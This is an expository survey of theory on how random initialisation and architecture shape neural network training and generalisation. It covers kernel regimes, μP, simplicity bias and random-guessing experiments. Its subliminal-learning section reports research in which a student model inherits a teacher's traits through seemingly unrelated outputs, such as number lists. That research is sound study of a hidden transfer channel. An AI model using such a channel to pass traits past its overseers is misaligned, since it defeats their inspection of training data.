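A random starting vector v lies almost exactly on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the training outputs depend on only m of those dimensions. A random point on a high-dimensional sphere has almost none of its length in any few chosen directions. With n = 10,000 and m = 10, the part of v that affects the training outputs has a length of about √(10/10,000), or 0.03. A solution also has only small values in those ten directions, and the other directions can stay as they are, so the starting point is already close to a solution.

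The proof covers "any target function" only in the sense that the network matches the target at the m training inputs. Amari also notes that the argument fails once m exceeds roughly √n, which is about 100 examples at a width of 10,000. The argument does not address generalisation, and it would work equally well for random labels. Gradient descent never moves the weights along the free directions, so in this regime much of the random initialisation remains in the trained network and can affect its outputs on new inputs.

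### Lazy training and feature learning

The main objection to the kernel theory is that its networks learn no features. If each hidden unit's signal changes by about 1/√n during training, then in the limit of infinite width it does not change at all, and the trained network's hidden layers are as random as the untrained network's. Researchers define feature learning in different ways, but as Simon and colleagues point out, all the definitions require at least that hidden activations move away from their starting values. A theory in which they don't move cannot explain how an image network develops units that detect edges.

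Chizat and Bach named this regime lazy training and traced it to the scale of the output. If we replace the factor 1/√n with α/n, a coordinated change δ in every outgoing weight changes the output by about αδ, so changing the output by 1 takes a δ of about 1/α. Setting α = √n gives the kernel regime again. With α = 1, each weight has to move by an amount comparable to its own size, however wide the network is, and features change. The initial output then shrinks to zero as the width grows, but it can still reach a useful size during training. The gradient of each weight also shrinks like 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n for the weights to move far enough.

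Width alone therefore does not determine which of the two regimes a network is in. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, training a ReLU network of 200 hidden units to imitate a fixed network of three. Changing one multiplier, α, determined whether the network found the structure of its target. With α = 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. With α = 0.1, the weights grew substantially and their directions gathered around those of the three target units.

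In 2019, Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and used it to classify photographs from CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was about 77%, roughly six percentage points lower than that of a finite network of the same design trained without extras such as batch normalisation. Most of the accuracy in that comparison therefore did not require learned features. The gap can be much larger for targets with hidden structure. For example, if the target depends on only one direction among thousands, a network that learns features can turn its first-layer weights towards that direction, and theorists have proved that it then needs fewer examples than a kernel method. Simon and colleagues conclude that predictions of how much data a real network needs are often too high when they are based on linearised networks.

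The linear approximation may suit fine-tuning better, in which engineers briefly train an existing language model on a new task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime. But fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so the kernel reflects what the model has learned and not just its random initialisation.

### How engineers use the scaling rules

Yang and Hu extended the analysis to deep networks in 2021. They wrote each setting, such as the learning rate, as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training from exploding or stalling as the width grows. Some of these choices leave the features fixed during training, and the rest let them change. They recommended the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which lets the features in every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable.

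μP is useful in practice because good settings stay good as the network grows. Under the standard rules, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as its width increases, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Under μP it stays nearly constant, so they can search on small models instead. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights this way and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model beat the published scores of the original model of that size, and the search took only 7% as much compute as training the large model.

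Transferring hyperparameters from narrow networks to wide ones is probably the most useful application of infinite-width theory so far, though the theory does not fully explain why it works. The limit assumes infinite width and a fixed dataset size, whereas real models have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. Transfer works only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width increases, and Simon and colleagues report only partial explanations of why they do. For depth, even the right limit is uncertain. Training is stable whether each layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/depth or 1/√depth, but the two choices produce qualitatively different transformers.

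### Directions that an architecture neglects

A network that learns features may still be limited by its initial state. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) opens with an example in which two classes form concentric circles in a plane. The plane lies in a space with many more dimensions, and the other dimensions contain only noise. A plain multilayer perceptron learns to separate the circles however the plane is tilted. ResNet18, a much larger image network with convolutions and skip connections, seldom generalises when the tilt is random, and instead uses the noise to fit the training examples.

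To explain this, they measure how sensitive random networks of a given type are to changes in the input. The average geometry is the matrix

G = average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

taken over random weights and random inputs, where ∇ₓf lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the input numbers. For a direction u of unit length, uᵀGu is the mean squared sensitivity along u. A multilayer perceptron is equally sensitive in all directions. Convolution and pooling (averaging over positions in the image) make a network far more sensitive in some directions than in others.

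Movahedi and colleagues prove how the geometry first changes at the very start of training in two kinds of network. In a wide perceptron with one hidden layer, it changes in proportion to S, the covariance matrix of the data. In a simple convolutional network without ReLU, it changes in proportion to GSG, so the network's sensitivity hardly changes in directions to which it is insensitive at initialisation. Their geometric invariance hypothesis is a conjecture that this extends to other architectures and to the rest of training, although sensitivity in these directions may still grow very slowly.

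They tested it by giving CIFAR-10 photographs artificial labels that depended on a single direction, then training three image architectures until they fitted every training example. Test accuracy fell as the chosen direction moved down the GSG ranking, and it fell sooner when the labels followed a curve or a wave along that direction instead of a simple threshold. In another experiment, the networks could classify the images using either a simple linear feature or a more complicated one. The networks used the linear feature when it lay in a high-ranked direction, but relied increasingly on the complicated one as the linear feature moved to lower-ranked directions. A general preference for simple functions would not produce this shift.

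These experiments are good evidence that architecture leaves a lasting bias that researchers can measure before training. However, the tests on photographs left out normalisation layers, which practical networks usually have. The effect on natural labels was also small. When Movahedi and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet18 reached 54.4% accuracy if they kept the images that best matched G, and 52.4% if they kept a random selection. Because G is an average over many random draws, the experiments concern what all networks of one type have in common, and they leave open whether a network's particular starting weights still matter.

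### Subliminal learning

The particular draw of initial random weights can matter a great deal for one kind of transfer between networks. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student network acquires a trait of its teacher by imitating outputs that seem unrelated to it. Their small demonstration uses handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. Its auxiliary outputs are not trained, and change only because the hidden layers beneath them do. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, and learns only to reproduce the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

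The student can then recognise digits, although its training data contained none. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times and found an average accuracy of 55.28%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) report 75.16% accuracy in their version of the experiment when the two networks shared a starting point, and 9.52% when they did not.

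Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about a single training step. Suppose that teacher and student both start at θ₀, and that the teacher takes one step Δ_T = −η_T∇L, where L is its digit loss. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights, for some noise image. The teacher's step changes its auxiliary outputs by about JΔ_T. A student that takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference from these outputs moves by

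Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and the overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the image and whatever the auxiliary outputs mean. Since the teacher moved downhill on the digit loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged, to first order. The square appears only because both networks have the same J at the same starting point. From a different random start, the teacher's step is just an arbitrary direction to the student.

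Li and colleagues restate the argument with a tangent kernel that links the auxiliary outputs to the digit outputs. They add that a larger number of auxiliary outputs can carry more of the teacher's movement, and that noise images work better than structured ones because they excite the hidden layers in more directions.

Real training takes hundreds of steps, and one step is weak evidence about the rest, so Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap throughout training. The gradient for imitating the auxiliary outputs had a positive cosine with the gradient for classifying digits on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, in a network with about 270,000 weights. They then removed the shared component from each update whenever it was positive. The student imitated the auxiliary outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy dropped to 10.14%. This is convincing evidence that the tiny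 overlap causes the transfer. The change must also involve the weight matrices, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy close to chance when only the student's biases could change.

The skill still came from the digits the teacher was trained on. The random start gave the teacher and student a common set of coordinates, so the teacher's changes had the same effect in the student. Das and colleagues found that a good training recipe removes the effect of the starting scale on accuracy, but a network can evidently reach good accuracy and still carry traces of its random draw.

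The role of random initialisation is less clear in language models. When a teacher model that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, a student model trained on those lists may acquire the same preference. Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network, which scrambles meaning so thoroughly that only a student with the same internal structure can recover it.

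*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the requirement directly, using families of small language models that share some properties and differ in others. The percentages below are the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. The gains are the median increase, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming the animal.

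| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Random start, but not data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order or text collection, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

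A shared random start clearly helps transfer in Pythia but gives no visible advantage in OLMo, and it isn't necessary in either. Some of the signal is also simpler than the random-network account suggests. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent draws that kept only the frequency of each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

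Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when all the weights were trained, and it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but their model had 160 million weights, whereas Nief and colleagues mainly used models with four and seven billion.

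## Which functions do random networks tend to compute?

Two untrained networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. The parameter-function map is therefore usually many-to-one, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. The prior over functions measures this:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here f_θ is the function that the weights θ produce, p(θ) is the probability density of the initial weights, and the bracket is 1 if f_θ = f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that produces f, weighted by p(θ).

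To estimate P(f), researchers choose a finite list of inputs, turn each output into "yes" or "no", and treat two networks as computing the same function if they agree on the whole list. They then draw the weights many times and count how often each function appears. With N draws, they cannot measure probabilities much below 1/N.

### A theorem for a single unit

For a perceptron, the simplest case, the probability of some functions can be calculated without sampling. A perceptron with n inputs, each 0 or 1, and random weights w outputs 1 if w · x is above zero and 0 otherwise. With n = 7, there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label them. If all labellings were equally likely, the function that always outputs 0 would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low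 entropy* that its probability is 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

Their theorem states that T, the number of inputs that get a "yes", is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The idea of the proof is to fix the sizes of the weights and vary only their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 3, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Weights | Input (0, 0) | Input (1, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 1) | T |
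|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| −1, 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, −3 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| −1, −3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

Each sign pattern gives a different T. The same holds for any n and any sizes, except that two patterns can give the same T with probability zero. So if all 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely, all 2ⁿ values of T are too.

Only one function has T = 0, so it has the full probability of 1/128. For middling values of T, the same probability is divided among many functions. With five inputs, for example, the perceptron can compute 370 functions with T = 16, so their average probability is 1 in 11,840, compared with 1 in 32 for the function that always outputs "no".

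The comparison with 2⁻¹²⁸ exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a perceptron cannot compute most of the 2¹²⁸ functions. Mingard and colleagues fitted a curve to their samples that suggests it can compute roughly 400 million of them when n = 7. If those functions were all equally likely, the constant "no" would still be about three million times less likely than it is.

The theorem holds when the perceptron has no bias term, the weight distribution stays the same when any weight changes sign (as with a Gaussian of mean zero), and the inputs are coded as 0 and 1. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, opposite inputs get opposite answers, so T is always exactly half the number of inputs and the preference for lopsided functions disappears. Adding ReLU layers or a sufficiently variable bias term restores it. For infinitely wide ReLU networks without biases, Mingard and colleagues also proved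 that adding a layer never increases the average entropy of the labelling, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that get a "yes". This is consistent with the way random ReLU layers shrink the angles between inputs, so that a very deep network almost always gives every input the same answer.

A preference for lopsided answers may be of little use for tasks with evenly sized classes, but among functions with the same T, simpler ones also tend to be more likely. For example, the function that copies one of its five inputs and ignores the rest has T = 16 and the maximum entropy. It is still about three times as likely as the average function with T = 16 if the weights come from a uniform distribution, and about ten times as likely if they are Gaussian.

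### Sampling larger networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output. These networks can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of their inputs. In the largest experiment, they drew the weights 10¹⁰ times, and some functions came up many times. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function even twice in that many draws would be less than one in a billion billion.

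To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, its answers to all inputs in a fixed order. The ideal measure would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. They used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression instead, which looks for repeated patterns as it reads the string. A string such as 010101… gets a low value, and a record of coin tosses a high one. All the frequent functions had low complexity, and their probabilities stayed below a bound of the form

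P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants for the network. Each additional unit of complexity therefore lowers the ceiling by the same factor. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the overall spread of probabilities.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory and applies to many simple maps that send a large number of inputs to the same output. Mingard and colleagues point out two gaps in the argument. The rigorous version uses the true Kolmogorov complexity, so theory does not fully explain why computable substitutes work so well. The bound also shows only that any strong bias must be towards simple outputs, not that a bias exists. The perceptron theorem proves that one exists, but for a much weaker network.

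Valle Pérez and colleagues also ranked the functions by frequency and found that probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/rank. If that continued through all 2¹²⁸ functions, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation. For a more realistic check, they sampled the labels that random four-layer convolutional networks gave to 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The more likely labellings were again simpler, as measured by how often a small change to a photograph changes its label.

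### How many bits must change

Compressibility is hard to analyse mathematically. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved results about a more tractable property, which is how many input bits must be flipped to change the network's classification. They studied very wide networks that classify strings of n bits, with each bit coded as −1 or +1.

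For a random ReLU network that classifies strings of n bits, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away when n is large. If bits are flipped in a random order instead, the average number of flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n and is about n/3 in simulations. For 1,000 bits, this means at least about 5 flips to reach the nearest string with a different label, and about 330 flips in a random order. For a labelling chosen uniformly from all possible labellings, the nearest string with a different label is on average one flip away, and random flipping takes two flips on average, regardless of n.

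A rough calculation explains these numbers. Flipping one bit lowers the cosine between the old and new inputs from 1 to 1 − 2/n. In a wide ReLU network without biases, the correlation between the two outputs is about the same, so the output typically changes by 2/√n times its usual size. Random flips partly cancel, so h of them change the output by about 2√(h/n) times its usual size, which is enough to reverse the answer once h is about n/4. Well-chosen flips all change the output in the same direction, and the most effective bits have about √(ln n) times the typical effect, so about √(n/ln n) flips are enough.

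The result also shows that a function with a short description can be improbable. The parity function outputs "yes" if the string has an odd number of ones. A very short program can compute it, but flipping any single bit changes its output, so a random network is exponentially unlikely to compute it. De Palma and colleagues conclude that all functions that are insensitive in their sense are simple, but many simple functions are not insensitive. Random networks therefore tend to compute insensitive functions, rather than simple functions in general.

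The growth with n holds for other activations, but the constant factor may differ. In a tanh network with large weights, this factor can shrink exponentially with depth, so a deep network of this kind may have little insensitivity to changes in input strings of realistic length.

### Which parts of a network make its functions simple

Most of this evidence concerns plain ReLU networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues examined whether the preference for simple functions holds for neural networks in general. They gave random networks the two coordinates of each point on a 64 × 64 grid in a square and recorded the outputs as a greyscale picture of the function. They then measured the complexity of each picture in three ways.

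- **Fourier frequency.** A Fourier transform writes the picture as a sum of waves. The complexity is the average frequency, with each wave weighted by its size: Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|, where f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k. Slow changes across the picture give a low value and fine texture a high one.
- **Polynomial order.** This is the same kind of average, but the picture becomes a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, and the order of each polynomial replaces the frequency.
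- **Compressibility.** They rounded the outputs to ten levels and ran Lempel–Ziv compression on the resulting sequence. The complexity is the size of the dictionary of patterns that the algorithm builds.

The three measures agreed closely, although they capture different things. Their results for random multilayer perceptrons were as follows.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
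|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (activations similar to ReLU) | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Width | None |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the influence of weight size |
| Residual connections | Bring complexity close to the lowest levels for every activation, at any depth |
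| Gating (multiplying one set of activations by another) | Raises complexity with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

Some of these effects are easy to explain. Doubling w in sin(wx) doubles the frequency of the wave, but doubling it in ReLU(wx) only makes the ramp steeper, without changing its shape. Layer normalisation undoes any change in a signal's scale before the signal reaches the activation. Residual connections let the signal bypass the nonlinear functions that would otherwise make it more complicated. For tanh, large weights also put the network in the chaotic regime, where similar inputs end up far apart.

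The weight distribution mattered much less. Gaussian, uniform and long-tailed distributions gave similar results. To test weights of the sizes that training produces, Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph from part of its pixels, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, while networks with the other activations kept some of their complexity. So a ReLU network can compute a complicated function, but only with a precise arrangement of weights that a random draw is very unlikely to produce.

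*Neural Redshift* therefore narrows the general claim. Random networks tend to compute functions of a particular level of complexity, which is low if the network contains parts such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers settled on these parts partly because they suit real data, and not only because they keep gradients stable. This is plausible but hard to test, because the parts do both. The pictures also show functions of only two inputs, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph.

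### An architecture with no preference

To find out whether a network needs such a preference at all, Teney and colleagues built one without it. Its output is a sum of waves

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ sin(k · x + φₖ)

over all the frequencies k that the grid can represent. It is a network with one hidden layer, sine activations and fixed incoming weights k. Gradient descent adjusts only the sizes aₖ and the offsets φₖ. With random values, every frequency is equally strong on average, and the picture looks like white noise.

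One network trained on 40% of the pixels of a photograph fitted those pixels perfectly, but its values for the rest looked random. A ReLU network trained on the same pixels filled the gaps with smooth areas, blurring some of the detail.

The neural tangent kernel explains the failure. Its value for two pixels is a sum of contributions from all the waves. Every frequency has equal weight, so the contributions nearly cancel unless the pixels are the same. A training step on one pixel therefore hardly changes the network's output at any other, and the network stores the training pixels as isolated points.

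This is a good counterexample to the idea that gradient descent leads to useful functions whatever the architecture, because the network had enough capacity and the optimiser worked. But the experiment shows only that having no preference is very bad, not that the lowest possible complexity is best or that frequency is the only property that matters.

### Random transformers

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares the sensitivity of random transformers with that of random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Sensitivity is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. Parity has a sensitivity of 1, a labelling chosen uniformly at random has about 0.5, and a function that depends on only k of its n bits has at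 most k/n.

Most of the experiments used strings of 20 bits. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, or from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the transformers mostly had very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were clearly more sensitive, though their sensitivity was still below 0.5. These weights are far larger than those engineers use. With Xavier initialisation, a standard choice in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity and the difference between them was smaller. The large difference is therefore more characteristic of the architectures' whole weight space than of the networks with which training usually starts.

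Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few input bits, with 10% of the training labels wrong. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs overfitted. This would be expected if the preference seen with random weights survived training, but the two architectures differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

Teney and colleagues tested a larger transformer by generating text from untrained copies of GPT-2. They gave each copy new random weights, started with one random token and added the most likely next token 100 times. The resulting sequences were fairly compressible. Much as in the small networks, ReLU lowered their complexity, while tanh and sine raised it. Teney and colleagues suggest that this preference for simple sequences could explain why trained language models tend to repeat themselves. The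 experiment does not test that explanation, and repetition in a trained model could also come from its training text or the method used to select tokens.

### When complex functions win by numbers

Even if each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, a random network may still usually compute something complex, because there are so many more complex functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, worked out how strong the preference has to be. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of complexity K is

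P(K) ∝ 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

With α = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α = 0.9, increasing complexity by 100 units makes an individual function about 10²⁷ times less likely, but the functions at the higher level are together about 1,000 times more likely than those at the lower level.

They tested this with tanh networks of ten layers and seven binary inputs, because larger initial weights move such networks into the chaotic regime and weaken the preference. Earlier studies mostly used ReLU networks, whose preference barely changes with weight size, so researchers could not vary the preference to see whether generalisation changed too.

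With σ_w = 1, P(K) was nearly flat. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions made up most of the samples. Mingard and colleagues then trained networks with each σ_w on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. For simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors and usually learned functions more complex than the target, while those with σ_w = 1 most often learned simpler ones. For very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ labellings that fit the training half did no better than chance on any target.

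On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and greater depth also increased both the complexity of the random functions and the test error. When Mingard and colleagues made the MNIST task more complex by giving some images wrong labels, the advantage of smaller initial weights shrank.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the strength of the preference matters, but changing the initial weights also changes the gradients and how far the features move during training. Mingard and colleagues partly address this with calculations for infinitely wide networks that involve no gradient descent. The results closely matched the trained networks on the small binary task. However, they trained their image networks with plain SGD, and Das and colleagues found that a well-tuned training recipe can remove the effect of the scale of the initial weights on accuracy. Showing how closely trained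 networks follow the prior in general would require separate evidence.

### Targets that are not simple

If networks generalise because they are biased towards functions about as complex as the one underlying the data, they should fail to generalise when the complexities differ. Teney and colleagues tested this with modular arithmetic. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer is "yes" if dividing their sum by M leaves a remainder of at most M/2. As the sum rises, the answer switches back and forth between "yes" and "no", more often when M is smaller.

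A ReLU network generalised for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4 it could reach perfect training accuracy but did not generalise. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions when they multiplied the input of each activation by a suitable constant. For Gaussian activations, the best constant was larger for the faster-switching versions, as expected if a network's preferred complexity has to match the target's. But some activations failed whatever the constant, so matching the complexity is not enough.

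A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In another of their experiments, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and during training both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a low preferred complexity relied on the colour, which is the easier cue. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate preferred complexity and fell at higher ones.

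Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, looked for the same trade-off in CLIP, a family of large models trained to match images with text. They adjusted trained models by smoothing their activations or rescaling their normalisation layers, and fine-tuned them for several tasks. Models with a stronger preference for simple functions did better on images that differed from the fine-tuning data. More complex models were better at resisting adversarial attacks tailored to each model, in which an attacker alters an image slightly to cause an error.

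Chang and colleagues argue that a common measure of complexity, which adds up how much the output changes as one image gradually turns into another, fails to distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For one CLIP model, this measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 however much they smoothed the activations, while their own measure, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image detail to its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The Fourier measure in *Neural Redshift* avoids the problem of large outputs because it divides by the total size of the coefficients. All the CLIP models had already been trained on a huge collection of images, so these results concern the level of simplicity that suits a task and provide little evidence about how much simplicity was present before training.

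## Do networks found by random guessing generalise?

Random networks built from standard parts tend to compute simple functions. Researchers can test whether this tendency is enough for generalisation by training a network without an optimiser. The procedure, called Guess and Check, draws all the network's weights at random and redraws them all until the network gets every training example right.

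Guess and Check returns each function f that fits the training data with probability

P(f) / P(fit)

where P(fit) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The training data rule some functions out, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. For the inputs −1 and +1, the tiny network f(x) = v · ReLU(wx) gives "no, no" in half of all random draws and "no, yes" in a quarter. If the training data consist of the input −1 with the label "no", only these draws fit. Two out of three of them give "no" for +1, although the data contain no information about +1.

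### What guessing isolates

Guess and Check uses no gradients and follows no path through weight space, so if the networks it finds do well on new examples, their success comes from the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data. If gradient descent does better with the same architecture and examples, the difference is due to the optimiser. This makes Guess and Check a useful control, even though nobody would use it in practice.

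In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 conference paper, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this control and explained their results with the volume hypothesis, the idea that most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data belongs to networks that generalise well. "Volume" here means probability under the chosen weight distribution, because there is no uniform distribution over unlimited weights. The hypothesis is about total volume, so each region of good settings can be small if there are enough of them, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out.

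Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the task as well as the network. In the tiny example, two thirds of the fitting volume generalises if the right answer for +1 is "no", but only one third does if it is "yes". In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) therefore argue that volume cannot be the basic explanation. They regard it as a consequence of simplicity bias, a property of the network and its weight distribution that can be defined without test data.

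### A search over about 1/p functions

Learning theory gives a condition under which guessing must work. Suppose a random draw computes exactly the target function, the one that produced the labels, with probability p. Guess and Check needs 1/p draws on average to find the target, and it stops when it does, if not before, because the target fits the training data. It therefore behaves like a search through about 1/p functions, however many the network could compute. Berchenko (2024) made this argument, as did Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*.

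The rest is a standard calculation. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of fresh examples fits n independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If the list contains 1/p functions, the chance that any such bad function on it fits all the training data is at most e^(−εn)/p. Setting this chance equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives the number of examples needed:

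n = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 99% confidence that the error is below 5%, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. If p = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, then n is about 370 examples. If p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, n is about 14,000. Each halving of p adds only about 14 examples, and the number of weights does not appear in the formula.

This version is slightly too optimistic, because the number of draws varies and depends on the training data. To account for this, Buzaglo and colleagues replaced ln(1/δ) with 3 ln(2/δ), which raises the two figures to about 600 and 14,200.

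They also derived a statement about volume. With N training examples, the share of the fitting volume whose error is ε or more is, with high probability, below

2 · exp(−(εN − ln(1/p)) / 6)

For p = 2⁻²⁰, ε = 0.05 and N = 2,000, this is about one millionth. So the volume hypothesis provably holds when the target is probable enough and there are enough examples.

The formula includes the number of examples but not computing time. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the guesser might need around 10³⁰¹ draws, far more than any computer could make. The guarantee is also weak for very small training sets. With 32 examples and p = 2⁻²⁰, the simple formula gives an error bound of 58%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between two classes.

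### Why a large network often imitates a small one

The argument is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p can be large enough if some small network, the teacher, could have produced the labels. This is because many settings of the weights in the large network, the student, compute the same function as the teacher.

Take networks with one hidden layer and no biases, and let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and all its other hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then be anything. With d inputs, k hidden units in the teacher and m in the student, this fixes only dk + m weights, so

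p ≥ Q^(−(dk + m))

A student with 100 inputs and 1,000 units has 101,000 weights, but if the teacher has three units, only 1,300 of those weights have to take particular values. With Q = 16, the formula for n then gives about 72,000 examples, whereas a classical guarantee that counts every possible setting of the student's weights would require 5.6 million. Doubling the student's width raises the 72,000 to about 128,000, so this bound still grows with width, but by far fewer examples than the classical one.

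With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero. *Deep lifts*, by Madhow and Wang, solves this for deep ReLU networks by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval in which the output barely changes. The proof switches off the surplus units with strongly negative biases, so the weights leading out of them are free. If a network of width w and depth d can represent the target closely, the guaranteed error of a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples is roughly proportional to

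w · d · W · D / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has about W²D weights, so here too the guarantee worsens more slowly than the number of weights grows.

Madhow and Wang extended the result to data with some wrong labels, which the random network must also fit. Their proof uses a small network with a narrow spike at each wrong label, so that the errors stay local. But if a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error of a network of width W is at least of the order of W · q. For a network 100 units wide with 1% wrong labels, W · q is 1, the highest possible error rate. The theorem therefore guarantees little for networks of realistic width with noisy labels, although such networks may do much better than the bound.

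All these results assume a small teacher network. Whether a small network could label photographs correctly is an empirical question. The theorems also do not compare guessing with gradient descent, which could need far fewer examples for the same target.

### The first comparison with gradient descent

That comparison needs experiments, and they can use only a few training examples, because a labelling chosen uniformly at random matches the labels of 32 examples in two classes about once in 4.3 billion tries. Chiang and colleagues trained on between 2 and 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and tested the networks on 10,000 others. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

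*Loss landscape is all you need* first checked that a network can fit the training data and still generalise badly. The slides for a talk on the paper report a LeNet that classified every training example correctly and all 10,000 test examples wrongly. Random guessing could in principle find such a network, but the networks it found reached test accuracies very similar to those of networks trained with SGD and well above those of linear models.

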